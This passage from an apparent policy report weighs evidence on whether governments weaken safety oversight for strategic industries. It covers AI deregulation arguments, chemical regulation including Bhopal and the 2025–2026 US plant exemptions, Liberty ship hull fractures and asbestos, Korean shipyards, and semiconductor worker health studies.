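Deregulation makes strategic sense only if a temporary increase in speed creates a lasting lead, and Abiri argues that leads in AI soon disappear. On one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model after spending about $6 million on training, although Abiri concedes that the full development cost was probably much higher.

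A short lead could still be valuable if a country used it before others caught up, or if AI sped up further AI research. Leads in manufacturing also last longer than leads in software. Anyone can run a copied model immediately, but copying a factory requires suppliers, skilled staff and precise machine tools. China, for example, still relies heavily on foreign robot makers. Abiri's evidence on fast-moving AI models is therefore only weak evidence against the value of an industrial lead.

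The case for deregulation also depends on it speeding up innovation enough to matter. Abiri argues that good rules can make innovation faster. Britain's financial regulator cut the average authorisation time by 40% for companies in its "sandbox", where they test new products under supervision. After Congress reformed American drug approval, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Abiri also cites Bradford's argument that Europe lags in technology mainly because of its capital markets, bankruptcy laws, immigration policy and labour markets, and much less because of its digital rules.

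These examples show that efficient regulation is faster than slow regulation, but they don't show that strict rules avoid delay or expense. Abiri's own evidence includes rules that caused one or the other. A mandatory security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share. A new domestic robot maker may be in a similar position. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be harmful, so this part of the argument supports well-designed rules more than strict ones.

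Finally, deregulation makes sense only if it adds more security than it removes. Abiri expects it to remove more, because rivals and criminals soon get the same tools. Propaganda becomes harder to trace when synthetic media is not labeled, and biological weapons become easier to make when DNA orders are not screened. In the long run, countries that race without safeguards may build AI that nobody can control.

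However, a country that restrains only itself leaves its rival's AI as dangerous as before. In Gan's two-country scenario, a limit on the leading country's monthly risk lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored. But when the follower is racing, the limit raises the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up.

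A pause by the leader alone works much better in the same scenario. If the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause. Both figures assume that the danger from both countries ends once either completes the most advanced AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous after that, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the chance at 79%.

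Abiri's security argument is convincing for some rules on industrial robots and weak for others. Software checks serve economic sovereignty directly, because a robot that a foreign government can hijack threatens the supply that reshoring was supposed to protect. The argument is weak for lockout rules, which require machines to be shut off during repairs, because a plant can keep delivering motors throughout an embargo even if its mechanics are being injured.

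## Chemicals: exemptions for existing products and plants

Chemical companies supply farms, hospitals, waterworks and arms factories, so governments had strategic reasons to protect them long before robots made reshoring affordable. Governments have also exempted chemical plants and products from safety rules many times, though often for reasons unrelated to dependence on foreign suppliers.

### The American law of 1976

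The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review new industrial chemicals before they went on sale and restrict existing ones that posed an "unreasonable risk". Companies could keep selling existing chemicals unless EPA restricted them. About 62,000 were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2006 these chemicals still made up three-quarters of the official list.

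EPA had to issue a regulation to make a company test an existing chemical. To justify it, the agency generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to a lot of it, often without the data that the tests would have produced. Companies therefore benefited from knowing little about their products' dangers. GAO's 1994 report *Toxic Substances Control Act* found that EPA had issued rules to control only nine chemicals in almost 18 years. EPA had reviewed about 2% of the 62,000 existing chemicals, and at that pace the rest would have taken another 700 years.

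Reviews of new chemicals were also weak because, as GAO reported in 2005, companies usually didn't have to test the chemicals beforehand. But old products still had an advantage over new, safer substitutes, which had to go through a review that the old products had skipped.

Asbestos showed how hard it was to remove an existing product from the market. In 1989 EPA banned most products containing it, estimating that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos could kill, but the law required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that gave enough protection. They held that EPA should have weighed the costs and benefits of milder options before turning to a ban. They also objected that banning asbestos pipe would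 cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved.

The judges had a point about asbestos pipe, but their reading of the law required EPA to analyse alternatives for each product before banning any of them. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, the ruling left little more than a ban on new uses. The legal scholar Rothschild (2024) notes that the law was long considered a dead letter afterwards. American asbestos use still fell sharply, largely because sick workers sued the manufacturers, so the weak statute makes the country look more tolerant of asbestos than it was.

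Congress rewrote the law in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement, told EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering costs, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, starting with ten. EPA also has to make a formal decision on each new chemical before anyone manufactures it. EPA still missed deadlines, which GAO attributed partly to gaps in the agency's workforce planning. In March 2024, EPA banned the last type of asbestos still used in the United States, but gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert.

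This episode doesn't meet the test of a strategic motive. Congress wrote in 1976 that regulation should not unduly impede innovation, which is an economic aim. Old chemicals got weaker oversight than new ones whatever their strategic value, whether they were ingredients of floor polish or of explosives. A state that leaves nearly all existing products alone is not making an exception for vital industries, even though asbestos went on harming people.

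### Bhopal

The Indian government wanted pesticides to be made in India, to protect the new high-yield crops without spending scarce foreign currency on imports. Union Carbide India, which was 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide, began mixing pesticides in the city of Bhopal in 1969. In 1975 the government licensed it to manufacture them there. In 1980 the plant began making methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very poisonous ingredient that it had previously imported from the United States.

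The plant stood next to crowded settlements. A 1975 city plan called for hazardous industries to move away from residents, but the plant stayed. After a gas leak killed a worker in December 1981, the journalist Rajkumar Keswani began warning in print of a catastrophe, and a safety team from the American parent company reported serious hazards. In December 1982 the state's labour minister told legislators that the factory was a large investment, not a small stone they could move elsewhere, and that it posed no danger to Bhopal.

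On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of MIC and set off a reaction that blew most of the MIC into the air. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration months earlier. The scrubber that should have neutralised the gas could not handle so much, the flare that should have burned it was out of service, and the water jets didn't reach high enough. Union Carbide blames a saboteur for the water and its critics blame careless pipe-washing, but neither account explains why so many safeguards were off, broken or too small.

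The death toll remains disputed. Indian authorities first counted 2,259 deaths and later recognised 5,295 for compensation. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people died within days and another 15,000 in the following twenty years. Families and officials buried or cremated many victims quickly, without full records, and doctors can rarely prove that the gas caused a death years later. The government also recorded more than 550,000 injuries.

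India's industrial policy explains why MIC was being made in Bhopal, but not why the company stored so much of it or switched off the refrigeration. Edward Munoz, a former head of the Indian company, testified that he had wanted only small amounts on site but that the American parent had insisted on large tanks. The plant was also losing money and selling far less than it could make, and managers had cut staff and maintenance. This resembles the thin margin in the motor example, except that the company, rather than the government, was cutting back on safety. Union Carbide also had an accident in the United States, where a leak of another chemical at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent about 135 people to hospital in August 1985.

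The state was responsible for the site and the inspections. Domestic production was official policy, and the minister's speech shows that the size of the investment counted against moving the plant. It is much less clear that the plant got special treatment, because Madhya Pradesh, the state that includes Bhopal, had about 15 inspectors for more than 8,000 factories, so ordinary factories went largely unchecked too. The harm at Bhopal was enormous and oversight was very weak, but the evidence does not prove that the state tolerated the danger because the product was strategic.

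Parliament passed the Environment (Protection) Act in 1986, which gave the national government broad powers over pollution and hazardous substances. A 1987 amendment to the Factories Act required committees to assess sites for hazardous plants, and required companies to tell workers and neighbours about the dangers. A 1991 law made insurance against accidents involving hazardous substances compulsory. Compensation was much weaker, as the government had sought $3.3 billion from Union Carbide but settled in 1989 for $470 million, or roughly $850 per recorded injury.

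### The American exemptions of 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence of a strategic motive comes from the United States. In May 2024 EPA tightened its air-pollution rule for more than 200 plants that make the ingredients of plastics, rubber and other products. EPA expected the change to remove over 6,200 tons of toxic pollution a year and to cut by 96% the number of people near the plants with an elevated cancer risk. Many plants also had to start measuring six pollutants at their fences by 15 July 2026, and the public would see the results from July 2027, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Communities Face Broken Promises on Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026).

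On 17 July 2025 President Trump gave some of these plants two more years to meet each deadline. The older standards still apply in the meantime. The exemption meets the test of a recorded strategic motive because he argued in the proclamation, published in the Federal Register (2025), that the rule could force shutdowns and "increase dependence on foreign producers" of materials needed for semiconductors, medicine and defence.

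The Clean Air Act allows such an exemption if the president determines that the technology needed to comply is not available and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. The president can renew it for two years at a time and must report it to Congress. No president had used this power before 2025.

NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* counts 50 exempted plants, 70% of them in Texas and Louisiana. They make up nearly a quarter of the plants under the rule. NRDC, an environmental group helping to bring the case, disputes that the technology is unavailable, since much of the rule is about better working practices, such as checking for leaks more often and repairing them promptly. Trump's proclamation contains no plant-by-plant evidence on this point.

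Companies had obtained these exemptions by sending an email. ProPublica's *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (2026) draws on at least 3,000 pages of the correspondence, which also covered eight other air-pollution rules. EPA told ProPublica that it forwarded the requests to the White House and played no part in the decisions. Two trade groups asked for a blanket exemption for about 640 companies, warning that their members would consider closing units or moving them abroad. The administration required individual requests instead, but seems to have refused few of them. One successful applicant, which burns coal waste to generate electricity and uses much of it to mine bitcoin, argued that its low compliance costs were important for national security.

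A second proclamation in July 2026 covered 20 more plants, bringing the total to about a third of those under the rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *Proclamation 11041* (2026) dates it to 9 July, while Human Rights Watch says it was announced on 13 July, two days before the fence monitoring was due to begin. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Grants Further Regulatory Relief from Burdensome EPA Restrictions* (2026) again cites chemicals for semiconductors, medical device sterilisation and defence.

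These plants now face weaker oversight than the other two-thirds, which make similar products with similar hazards. This difference formally meets the second test. But if the White House approved nearly everyone who asked, the difference may depend more on which companies emailed a request than on which ones the country needs. It may also be temporary. Gardiner (2026) reports in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* that the administration is rewriting the rule itself. If it relaxes the rule for every plant, the exemptions will look like an early stage of general deregulation. The administration has already followed this sequence with coal power, exempting 71 plants from a rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants and then rolling back the rule for the whole industry in February 2026.

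Evidence of increased danger is harder to find. Monitoring experts measured the air near the exempted Indorama plant in Port Neches, Texas, over five days in August 2026. They found carcinogens well above the levels the federal government considers safe, according to Political Wire's *Trump Waived the Pollution Rules at a Texas Plant* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. But the danger is not new. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Big polluters get exemptions. Your lungs don’t* describes what appears to be the same plant, in neighbouring Groves. A few years ago, EPA found that the cancer risk there from one gas, ethylene oxide, was 20 times the highest level it considers acceptable.

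The exemption therefore seems to have prolonged a known danger. Whether the air was worse as a result depends on how much the plant would have cut its emissions under the new rule. Fence monitors could have helped investigators estimate that, but the exemptions postponed them at the plants where the data would be most needed.

Environmental and community groups have sued five times over the exemptions for various industries. In the chemical case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Congress gave courts no power to review the president's findings on technology or security. It also argues that the groups have no standing to challenge the exemptions of 39 of the plants. If the courts accept the first argument, a president could exempt a plant on the grounds that the required technology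 is unavailable, even if its competitors already use it, and only Congress could object. Two Democratic senators proposed in April 2026 to require Congress's consent in advance.

Lipton and Joselow (2026) report in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* that Trump had exempted 202 facilities of all kinds by October 2026, and that about 3.3 million people lived within three miles of at least one of them. They also report that the chemical industry had failed to stop or delay the tougher rules through EPA, Congress and the courts before Trump returned to office. The companies had wanted relief for ordinary commercial reasons, and the national-security clause gave them a new way to get it.

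### Europe's opposite approach

Europe once treated old chemicals much as the United States did. Its inventory listed about 100,000 substances that were on the market before September 1981, and public authorities had to find the dangerous ones. In 2007 the EU replaced this system with REACH, a law that requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of any substance a year to register it and supply safety data. Companies can't legally sell such a substance without registering it. For the most worrying substances, they may also need permission for each use.

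The EU phased in the duty for existing chemicals. The 2010 deadline covered the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances, and deadlines for smaller volumes followed in 2013 and 2018. The law also lets member states exempt particular substances in specific cases where defence requires it. This national-security relief is narrower than a two-year exemption for a whole plant.

A 2002 study for the main German industry federation estimated that the plans for REACH could cost Germany up to 2.35 million jobs in the worst case. In 2003, the European Commission put the total cost to the EU at between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion. Job losses on the scale of the German forecast didn't happen, although lawmakers had softened the plans before they passed the law. REACH also applies to importers, so a foreign producer can't undercut a European one in the EU by skipping the tests on the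 same chemical. European producers have less protection against competition from finished goods made abroad and in export markets.

Requiring companies to supply evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence is good. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the registrations they checked for high-volume chemicals fell short of the requirements. A regulator still needs staff to read the files and the power to withdraw a registration.

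The Commission promised in 2020 to make REACH stricter and planned to propose the revision in 2022, but repeatedly postponed it. By 2025 it was presenting the revision mainly as a simplification. European producers were closing plants, largely because of high energy costs and weak demand, and also wanted relief from regulation. The Commission's plan for the industry that July combined simpler rules with an alliance to protect production of critical chemicals. Sovereignty had thus become an argument in the debate. However, simpler paperwork would count as tolerance only if critical chemicals got weaker checks than others.

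### What ended the exemptions

The Bhopal disaster led India to pass a new national law in about 18 months, after nearly three years of specific warnings had failed to move the plant. Where no single disaster forced the issue, lawmakers took decades. The American exemption for existing chemicals lasted 40 years, until 2016. By then several states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves, and much of the industry supported a national law to avoid differing state laws. The second US ban on asbestos came 35 years after the first. In Europe, the last deadline for registering old chemicals came 37 years after the cut-off date that defined them as old, and the rules changed mainly because officials found that they could never review so many substances themselves.

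Cancers appear slowly and one at a time, which probably helps explain the difference. Robot injuries are sudden, but they too usually affect one person at a time, so governments may face less pressure over them than their total number would justify.

The 2025 exemptions have not yet ended this way. The exempted plants now have until July 2028 to meet the fence-monitoring requirement, unless a president extends the deadline again or EPA removes the requirement first.

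## Shipbuilding: production targets and the safety of ships and workers

American chemical law mostly let companies keep making what they already made. In wartime, by contrast, ships were strategically important, and the government demanded far more of them than its yards had ever built. It was also the main customer, so it lost cargo when a ship broke, but it lost much less when a shipyard worker fell ill twenty years later.

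### The Liberty ships

Early in 1941, the US government told the Maritime Commission, its merchant shipping agency, to build 200 plain cargo ships, later called Liberty ships, to a single design. By July 1942, enemy attacks had sunk more American merchant ships than the yards had replaced, and by May 1944 the order for Liberty ships had grown to 2,690. These figures come from *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a report by the Senate's Special Committee Investigating the National Defense Program, led by Harry Truman, the future president.

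The first Liberty ship took 244 days from keel laying to delivery. The average fell to about 105 days by July 1942, just over 50 by June 1943 and later about 42. Yards saved time by building large sections in advance and by welding the steel plates instead of riveting them. Official investigators thought this speed and volume would have been impossible without welding.

Welding whole ships was still fairly new. The designers adapted an old British steamer design meant for riveting. There was no time to research a better steel, so the mills supplied the kind they made for riveted ships. Few people in the yards understood both welding and shipbuilding. A crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can run into the next one. The government knowingly mass-produced ships by a method with little track record, though it apparently didn't know how badly the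 steel would behave in the cold.

On 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon. That April the government set up a board of investigation, whose final report in 1946 covered 4,694 welded merchant ships of several types. About one in five of them (970) had fractured, according to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case study by the welding research organisation TWI.

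Most of the cracks were far from fatal. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) reports 25 ships whose deck or bottom broke completely across, and 26 deaths from structural failures. The article, published on a Kaiser history blog, defends the company, which built the *Schenectady*, but its figures come from the board.

### Why the hulls cracked

In *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, Williams and Ellinger (1949) of the National Bureau of Standards examined plates from 48 damaged ships. Most of the steel met its specifications, but these did not cover notch toughness, the energy that a small notched bar of the steel absorbs when a swinging pendulum breaks it. Plates in which cracks had started absorbed little energy at the temperature at which the ship had failed, usually between about −1 and 4 °C. Each crack began at a notch in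 the ship's structure where stress concentrates, such as a square hatch corner, a ladder opening or a faulty weld. Because the yards all worked from one design, well over a thousand ships had the same weak hatch corners.

Workmanship also mattered. Truman's committee compared yards that built nearly identical ships and found that 6.9% of the ships from Kaiser's Permanente No. 1 yard had fractured, versus 32.8% of those from Kaiser's Oregon yard. Some of the gap may reflect colder routes. But the board found that early in the war, yards generally disregarded planned welding procedures that seemed to slow production. Inspection was often too lax, which the committee blamed on low pay, a shortage of competent chief inspectors, and superiors who sometimes failed to support their staff.

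### Fixing the ships during the war

The Bureau of Standards recommended rounding the hatch corners in May 1943, and the yards received instructions to do so on 12 August. That same month the Bureau suggested adding something to stop a crack once it had started. By February 1944 engineers had worked out how to do this by cutting a slot in the deck and covering it with a separate plate. About 1,000 finished Liberty ships also received crack arresters, which cost more to add to them than to new ships, according to Sinclair (2008), *US built merchant ship structural failures*, a forum post summarising a book by Peter Elphick.

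Engineers made these changes before they fully understood the problem. In 1944 the board still suspected that welding locked harmful stresses into the hull. It concluded in its final report that such stresses contributed little, but rounding the corners was sensible under either explanation.

By May 1944, welded ships delivered up to June 1943 had suffered about 32 fracture incidents per 100 ships, and those delivered later about 9. The newer ships had spent less time at sea, which accounts for part of the difference. The yards were also building faster by then, and the committee concluded that attention to small details had saved time in the long run. In the motor model, every increase in safety raises the producer's costs, but these yards seem to have started out so careless that they could make some safety improvements without raising their overall costs.

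However, Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found evidence that part of the measured rise in productivity came from a decline in quality. Both findings can be true if haste caused some defects while better designs and training prevented more.

Ships could still break up after the wartime fixes. In February 1952 the tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* broke up and 13 men died, although both ships had the required crack arresters, according to the Mariners' Museum. A book that Cushing quotes says the *Pendleton* had passed a Coast Guard inspection that January with a year-old fracture still unrepaired. Wartime urgency can't explain that lapse, which came more than six years after the war ended.

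The Liberty programme clearly had a strategic motive. It probably also had weaker oversight, since the committee concluded that the new yards' early methods frequently fell below the standards that would otherwise have applied. It is less certain that the danger rose. Admiral Land of the Maritime Commission told the committee that more riveted ships than Liberty ships had failed completely, but he was defending his own programme with incomplete records. His count is also of little use without the number of riveted ships in service and their ages. Sinclair makes a more useful comparison, reporting that British-built welded ships cracked less often, partly because their steel contained more manganese relative to carbon. This suggests that American ships carried an avoidable risk, although using better steel might have delayed them.

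The government could also limit who bore that risk. It had converted some Liberty ships to carry troops, accepting "some risk" but planning to use them where enemy action was rare. After studying the fractures, the committee advised against using Liberty ships for troops or hospital patients except in a very great emergency, and then only with strengthened hulls and convoy protection. Following that advice would have exposed fewer people to hull failures without slowing the cargo programme.

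### Asbestos in the yards

Four days after the *Schenectady* broke, the Navy approved the U.S. Navy and Maritime Commission's *Minimum requirements for safety and industrial health in contract shipyards* (1943), and the Maritime Commission approved it on 9 February. The requirements covered hazards such as lead fumes and asbestos dust. Under the asbestos provisions, yards were to separate dusty work, provide ventilation or respirators, and give workers regular medical examinations.

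The authorities knew that asbestos dust was dangerous. Doctors had reported asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in the United States by 1930, according to the compliance firm J. J. Keller. Fleischer, Viles and colleagues (1946), in *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels*, called asbestosis a well-known industrial disease. They also explained that the Navy had valued asbestos pipe insulation because it was light as well as heat-resistant. While a treaty limited the tonnage of warships, every pound saved on insulation left more for armour, guns or ammunition.

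There is no good measure of how closely the yards followed the 1943 standards. An inspection of one important yard found considerable dust from pipe covering and a few workers who appeared to have asbestosis. Fleischer and colleagues then X-rayed 1,074 pipe coverers, found three cases and concluded that the work was not dangerous. But the rate was low mainly because the wartime workforce was so new. About 95% of the workers had done the job for less than ten years, and all three with the disease had done it for more than twenty. The rate was about 6% among the fifty or so workers with at least ten years' experience, compared with 0.3% overall.

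Nearly two decades later, *Asbestos Exposure During Naval Vessel Overhaul* (Marr, 1964) reported one death from asbestosis and several men on disability compensation among insulation workers at a naval shipyard. Workers breathed the dust when they cut and fitted insulation and when they tore it out for repairs. Marr warned that X-rays couldn't control the hazard, because the disease usually took at least seven years to develop. Asbestos cancers often take several decades. OSHA issued its first asbestos exposure limit in 1971, 28 years after the shipyard standards.

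Estimates of deaths from asbestos usually combine shipyards with other workplaces. In 1982, William Nicholson and colleagues estimated that past exposure to asbestos at work was causing about 8,200 cancer deaths a year in the United States. That annual total, only part of which came from shipyards, was more than 300 times the 26 deaths that the board attributed to hull failures.

Delay alone doesn't justify such different treatment. A planner who discounted the future at 3% a year would still give a death thirty years away 41% of the weight of a death today, enough to justify a lot of ventilation and respirators. But when a hull broke, investigators had a date, a place and a piece of steel to test, and the government had lost a ship it needed. A pipe coverer with damaged lungs might have worked in several yards, and the illness appeared long after the ships had sailed. Ventilating the yards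 would have saved lives without delivering any more cargo during the war.

Asbestos in the shipyards meets the test of harm, but it doesn't clearly meet the other two. The Navy had a strategic reason to use asbestos, which is different from a recorded decision to protect workers less for the sake of output. It is also not clear that shipyards faced weaker oversight than comparable civilian workplaces. Contract yards had detailed federal standards on paper when many other employers had none, and the country also neglected asbestos workers in ordinary industries.

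### South Korean shipyards

South Korea's government targeted shipbuilding as part of its heavy-industry drive in the 1970s, with both exports and defence in mind. The yards now rely heavily on subcontractors. On Labour Day 2017, two cranes collided at Samsung Heavy Industries' yard in Geoje, killing six people and injuring 25. BusinessWorld's *In South Korea's dangerous shipyards, subcontracted workers are most at risk* reports that all of them were subcontracted workers.

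However, subcontractors made up 90% of the workforce that day. If the cranes had struck people at random, there would have been about a 53% chance that all six of the dead were subcontracted workers. The accident therefore can't show that subcontracted workers face more danger than permanent ones. Comparing the risks would require death rates for each group, preferably for the same kinds of job.

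The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), in force since January 2022, lets courts punish business owners and senior managers who neglect their safety duties when a serious accident follows. A shipyard's duties extend to subcontracted workers at sites it effectively controls. The law first applied to firms with at least 50 employees and later to smaller ones, but it exempts workplaces with fewer than five. These workplaces account for 31% of deaths from industrial accidents, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Worker Voices Not Reflected in Workplace Safety Bill*. Workers feared that companies would hand dangerous tasks to these exempt firms.

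The evidence on the law's effect is weak so far. Deaths from industrial accidents across all industries fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, a drop of 7.1%, but the government declined to credit the Act, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The government was right to be cautious, because chance would produce a drop at least that large about one time in ten even if the underlying danger had stayed the same. The law was also in force for almost all of both years, so the figures don't compare deaths before and after it took effect. A better study would compare firms just above and below the original 50-employee threshold, using several years of data from before 2022.

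The Act may also have encouraged paperwork. Soon after it took effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported complaints that companies were preparing to avoid blame instead of preventing accidents. If so, inspectors could see much better records without any change in how people work in the shipyards.

South Korea has a documented strategic interest in shipbuilding, but that doesn't show that it tolerated deaths to protect the industry. The Act applies across industries and exempts workplaces based on their size, not their strategic value. Showing that the state tolerated deaths in shipyards would require evidence that they faced fewer inspections or lighter penalties than similarly dangerous workplaces, such as some construction sites.

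The Geoje deaths also complicate the contrast between cracked hulls and asbestos. The falling crane killed people immediately and in public, yet the main legal response came almost four years later and covered every industry. Visible harm may therefore bring fast reform mainly when it also threatens production, and a yard can replace a subcontracted worker much more easily than a wartime government could replace a ship.

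Korean yards are introducing welding robots, which could take people out of cramped and dangerous spaces. Chinese research on robots and serious accidents suggests the benefit could be large where the work is already very dangerous. But a welding robot would not have prevented the crane collision, and yards will still need people to move, repair and supervise the machines. If subcontractors do most of that work, injury figures that cover only a shipyard's own employees will leave out much of the remaining danger.

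## Semiconductors: secrecy and fast permits for strategic factories

Some of the chemicals used in semiconductor factories may have done damage slowly and out of sight, as asbestos did in shipyards. A chip factory, or fab, uses hundreds of chemicals to form circuits on silicon wafers, and companies guard their recipes closely. Governments that regard chips as strategic have reason to help these companies. South Korea restricts access to records of the chemicals in its chip plants, and the United States has dropped a federal environmental review for many of the fabs it subsidises.

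### Miscarriages in American plants

To print circuits, fabs coat each wafer with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist. In the 1980s photoresist often contained ethylene glycol ethers, solvents that had harmed reproduction in laboratory animals. The computer maker Digital Equipment paid for a survey at its plant in Hudson, Massachusetts, and Pastides and colleagues published the results in 1988. A later Korean study, *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*, credits them with the first data on reproductive harm in the industry.

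Among women who worked in diffusion, where hot gases change the silicon's electrical properties, seven of 18 pregnancies ended in miscarriage. In photolithography, where workers handled photoresist, five of 16 did. The rate was about 18% among women outside fabrication, so the relative risk was 2.2 for diffusion and 1.8 for photolithography. But at an 18% rate, chance alone would produce at least five miscarriages in 16 pregnancies about one time in seven.

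The Semiconductor Industry Association then supported two larger studies by the University of California. One used questionnaires and medical records on past pregnancies at 14 companies and found that fabrication workers had about 1.4 times the miscarriage risk of other employees. The other tested women's urine to detect pregnancies that ended early and found a smaller and less certain increase. IBM paid for a Johns Hopkins University study of 1,150 pregnancies among female employees and the wives of male employees at two plants. Women with the highest exposure to glycol ethers had 2.8 times the miscarriage risk of unexposed women, and the risk rose with exposure, which is better evidence that the solvents caused miscarriages than a simple comparison between departments.

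*Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2019) pooled six studies, mostly American, of women who worked between 1980 and 1993. Fabrication workers had 1.29 times the risk of miscarriage of other women (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.57). If 11% of pregnancies would otherwise end in miscarriage, that means about three more per 100. The relative risk was 1.43 in the four cohort studies, which compare miscarriage rates between jobs. It was 0.86 in the two case-control studies, which compare the past jobs of women who did and did not miscarry, but the interval was wide enough to include a moderate increase. Results for glycol ethers varied a lot between studies, and the pooled increase was not statistically significant.

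American chipmakers largely replaced these solvents in the 1990s. OSHA proposed tighter exposure limits in 1993 but withdrew the proposal ten years later, after industry had mostly stopped using the solvents. OSHA was slow, but its old limits also applied to paint makers, so it was not giving a strategic industry special treatment. Solvents from chip plants also leaked into Silicon Valley's groundwater, and Santa Clara County has more sites on the federal toxic clean-up list than any other county.

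### Chip workers in Asia

By then, much of the world's chip production had moved to Asia. In 2017, Cam Simpson reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that Korean scientists had found toxic glycol ethers in photoresist from Korean plants in 2009, long after American companies had promised to stop using them.

*Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) used South Korean health insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 to compare women at the country's three largest microelectronics companies with other women. The microelectronics workers in their twenties were 1.40 times as likely as employed women in general to receive treatment for a miscarriage, and those in their thirties 1.67 times. Bank employees are a better comparison, because they have stressful jobs but don't handle chemicals. The paper's relative risks against this group are 1.37 for women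 in their twenties, which is statistically significant, and 1.13 for those in their thirties, which is not. But the case counts in its table give the reverse, so the paper appears to have swapped the two results.

The claims data also didn't show how many women in each group were pregnant, or which chip workers handled chemicals. The Korean study that discusses Pastides's work had better information on both, and found no significant increase by main job overall. Only women in packaging, where workers enclose finished chips, had higher odds of miscarriage than clerical staff. Their odds were 2.21 times as high, and only for pregnancies before 2008, so the danger may have fallen. Kim and colleagues note that Korean workers used to handle chemicals by hand in processes that companies have since sealed and automated, although companies keep introducing new materials before anyone knows their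 effects.

### Leukaemia at Samsung

Hwang Yu-mi died of leukaemia in 2007, aged 22, after working at Samsung's chip plant in Giheung. The woman who worked beside her had died of the same disease the year before. Hwang's father, a taxi driver, began a campaign for recognition that grew into the workers' group Banolim.

By 2016, Banolim had documented more than 200 serious illnesses among former Samsung chip and display workers, 76 of them fatal, according to Claims Journal's *Trade Secret Protection Blocks Sick Samsung Workers From Data* (2016). Of the 56 people who had applied for government compensation, ten had won it, most after years in court, 23 had been rejected, and 23 were still awaiting a decision. A list of cases can't show that the work was dangerous, because any workforce that large will include some people with leukaemia. But the official safety studies weren't reliable either.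 In a case about another worker's death from leukaemia, a Seoul court found that she must have been exposed to more toxic chemicals than those studies had recorded (Claims Journal, 2013).

Samsung and Banolim agreed to binding arbitration in 2018. That November the company apologised and promised up to 150 million won (about $133,000) each to people who had become ill after working on its chip and display lines since 1984. Claimants did not have to prove what had caused their illness, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the work was responsible.

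In 2019, the government's Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency published a study that followed about 200,000 current and former workers at six chip companies over ten years. For women, it found these relative risks:

| Outcome | Compared with all women | Compared with employed women |
|---|---|---|
| Developing leukaemia | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Dying of leukaemia | 1.71 | 2.30 |
| Developing non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 1.71 | 1.92 |
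| Dying of non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 2.52 | 3.68 |

The risks are higher in the second column because of the healthy worker effect. The general population includes people too ill to work, so workers are healthier on average, and comparing them with everyone can hide a workplace danger. But *Health Status, Health-Related Factors and Work Environment in Korean Semiconductor Workers* notes that the investigation found few cases of these rare cancers and that doctors may have looked harder for them in chip workers.

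International evidence is weaker. *Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk*, a 2022 review of studies from several countries, found no significant link with cancer, but it attributes the remaining uncertainty to poor exposure data and unsuitable comparison groups. A Scottish plant included in *A comparison of meta-analysis results with and without adjustment* shows how much the comparison matters. Women there died of cancer 10% more often than expected from national rates, but their death rate from all causes was 25% below the national rate, so cancer accounted for an unusually large share of their deaths. There were only 23 cancer deaths, so chance could explain the pattern.

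### Workplace reports as national core technology

South Korean employers must regularly measure hazardous chemicals in their workplaces and report the results to the labour ministry. Sick workers want these reports as evidence. In 2018 the ministry decided to release reports on Samsung plants, and Samsung challenged the decision as a threat to its trade secrets.

That April, an expert committee of the trade ministry decided that the reports revealed "national core technology", a legal category for technology whose leak abroad could seriously harm the country's security or economy. According to The Asia Business Daily, the committee reasoned that competitors could infer Samsung's methods from the names of its processes and the types and amounts of chemicals it used. An administrative appeals commission accepted part of Samsung's case in July, and a court in Suwon did the same the next year.

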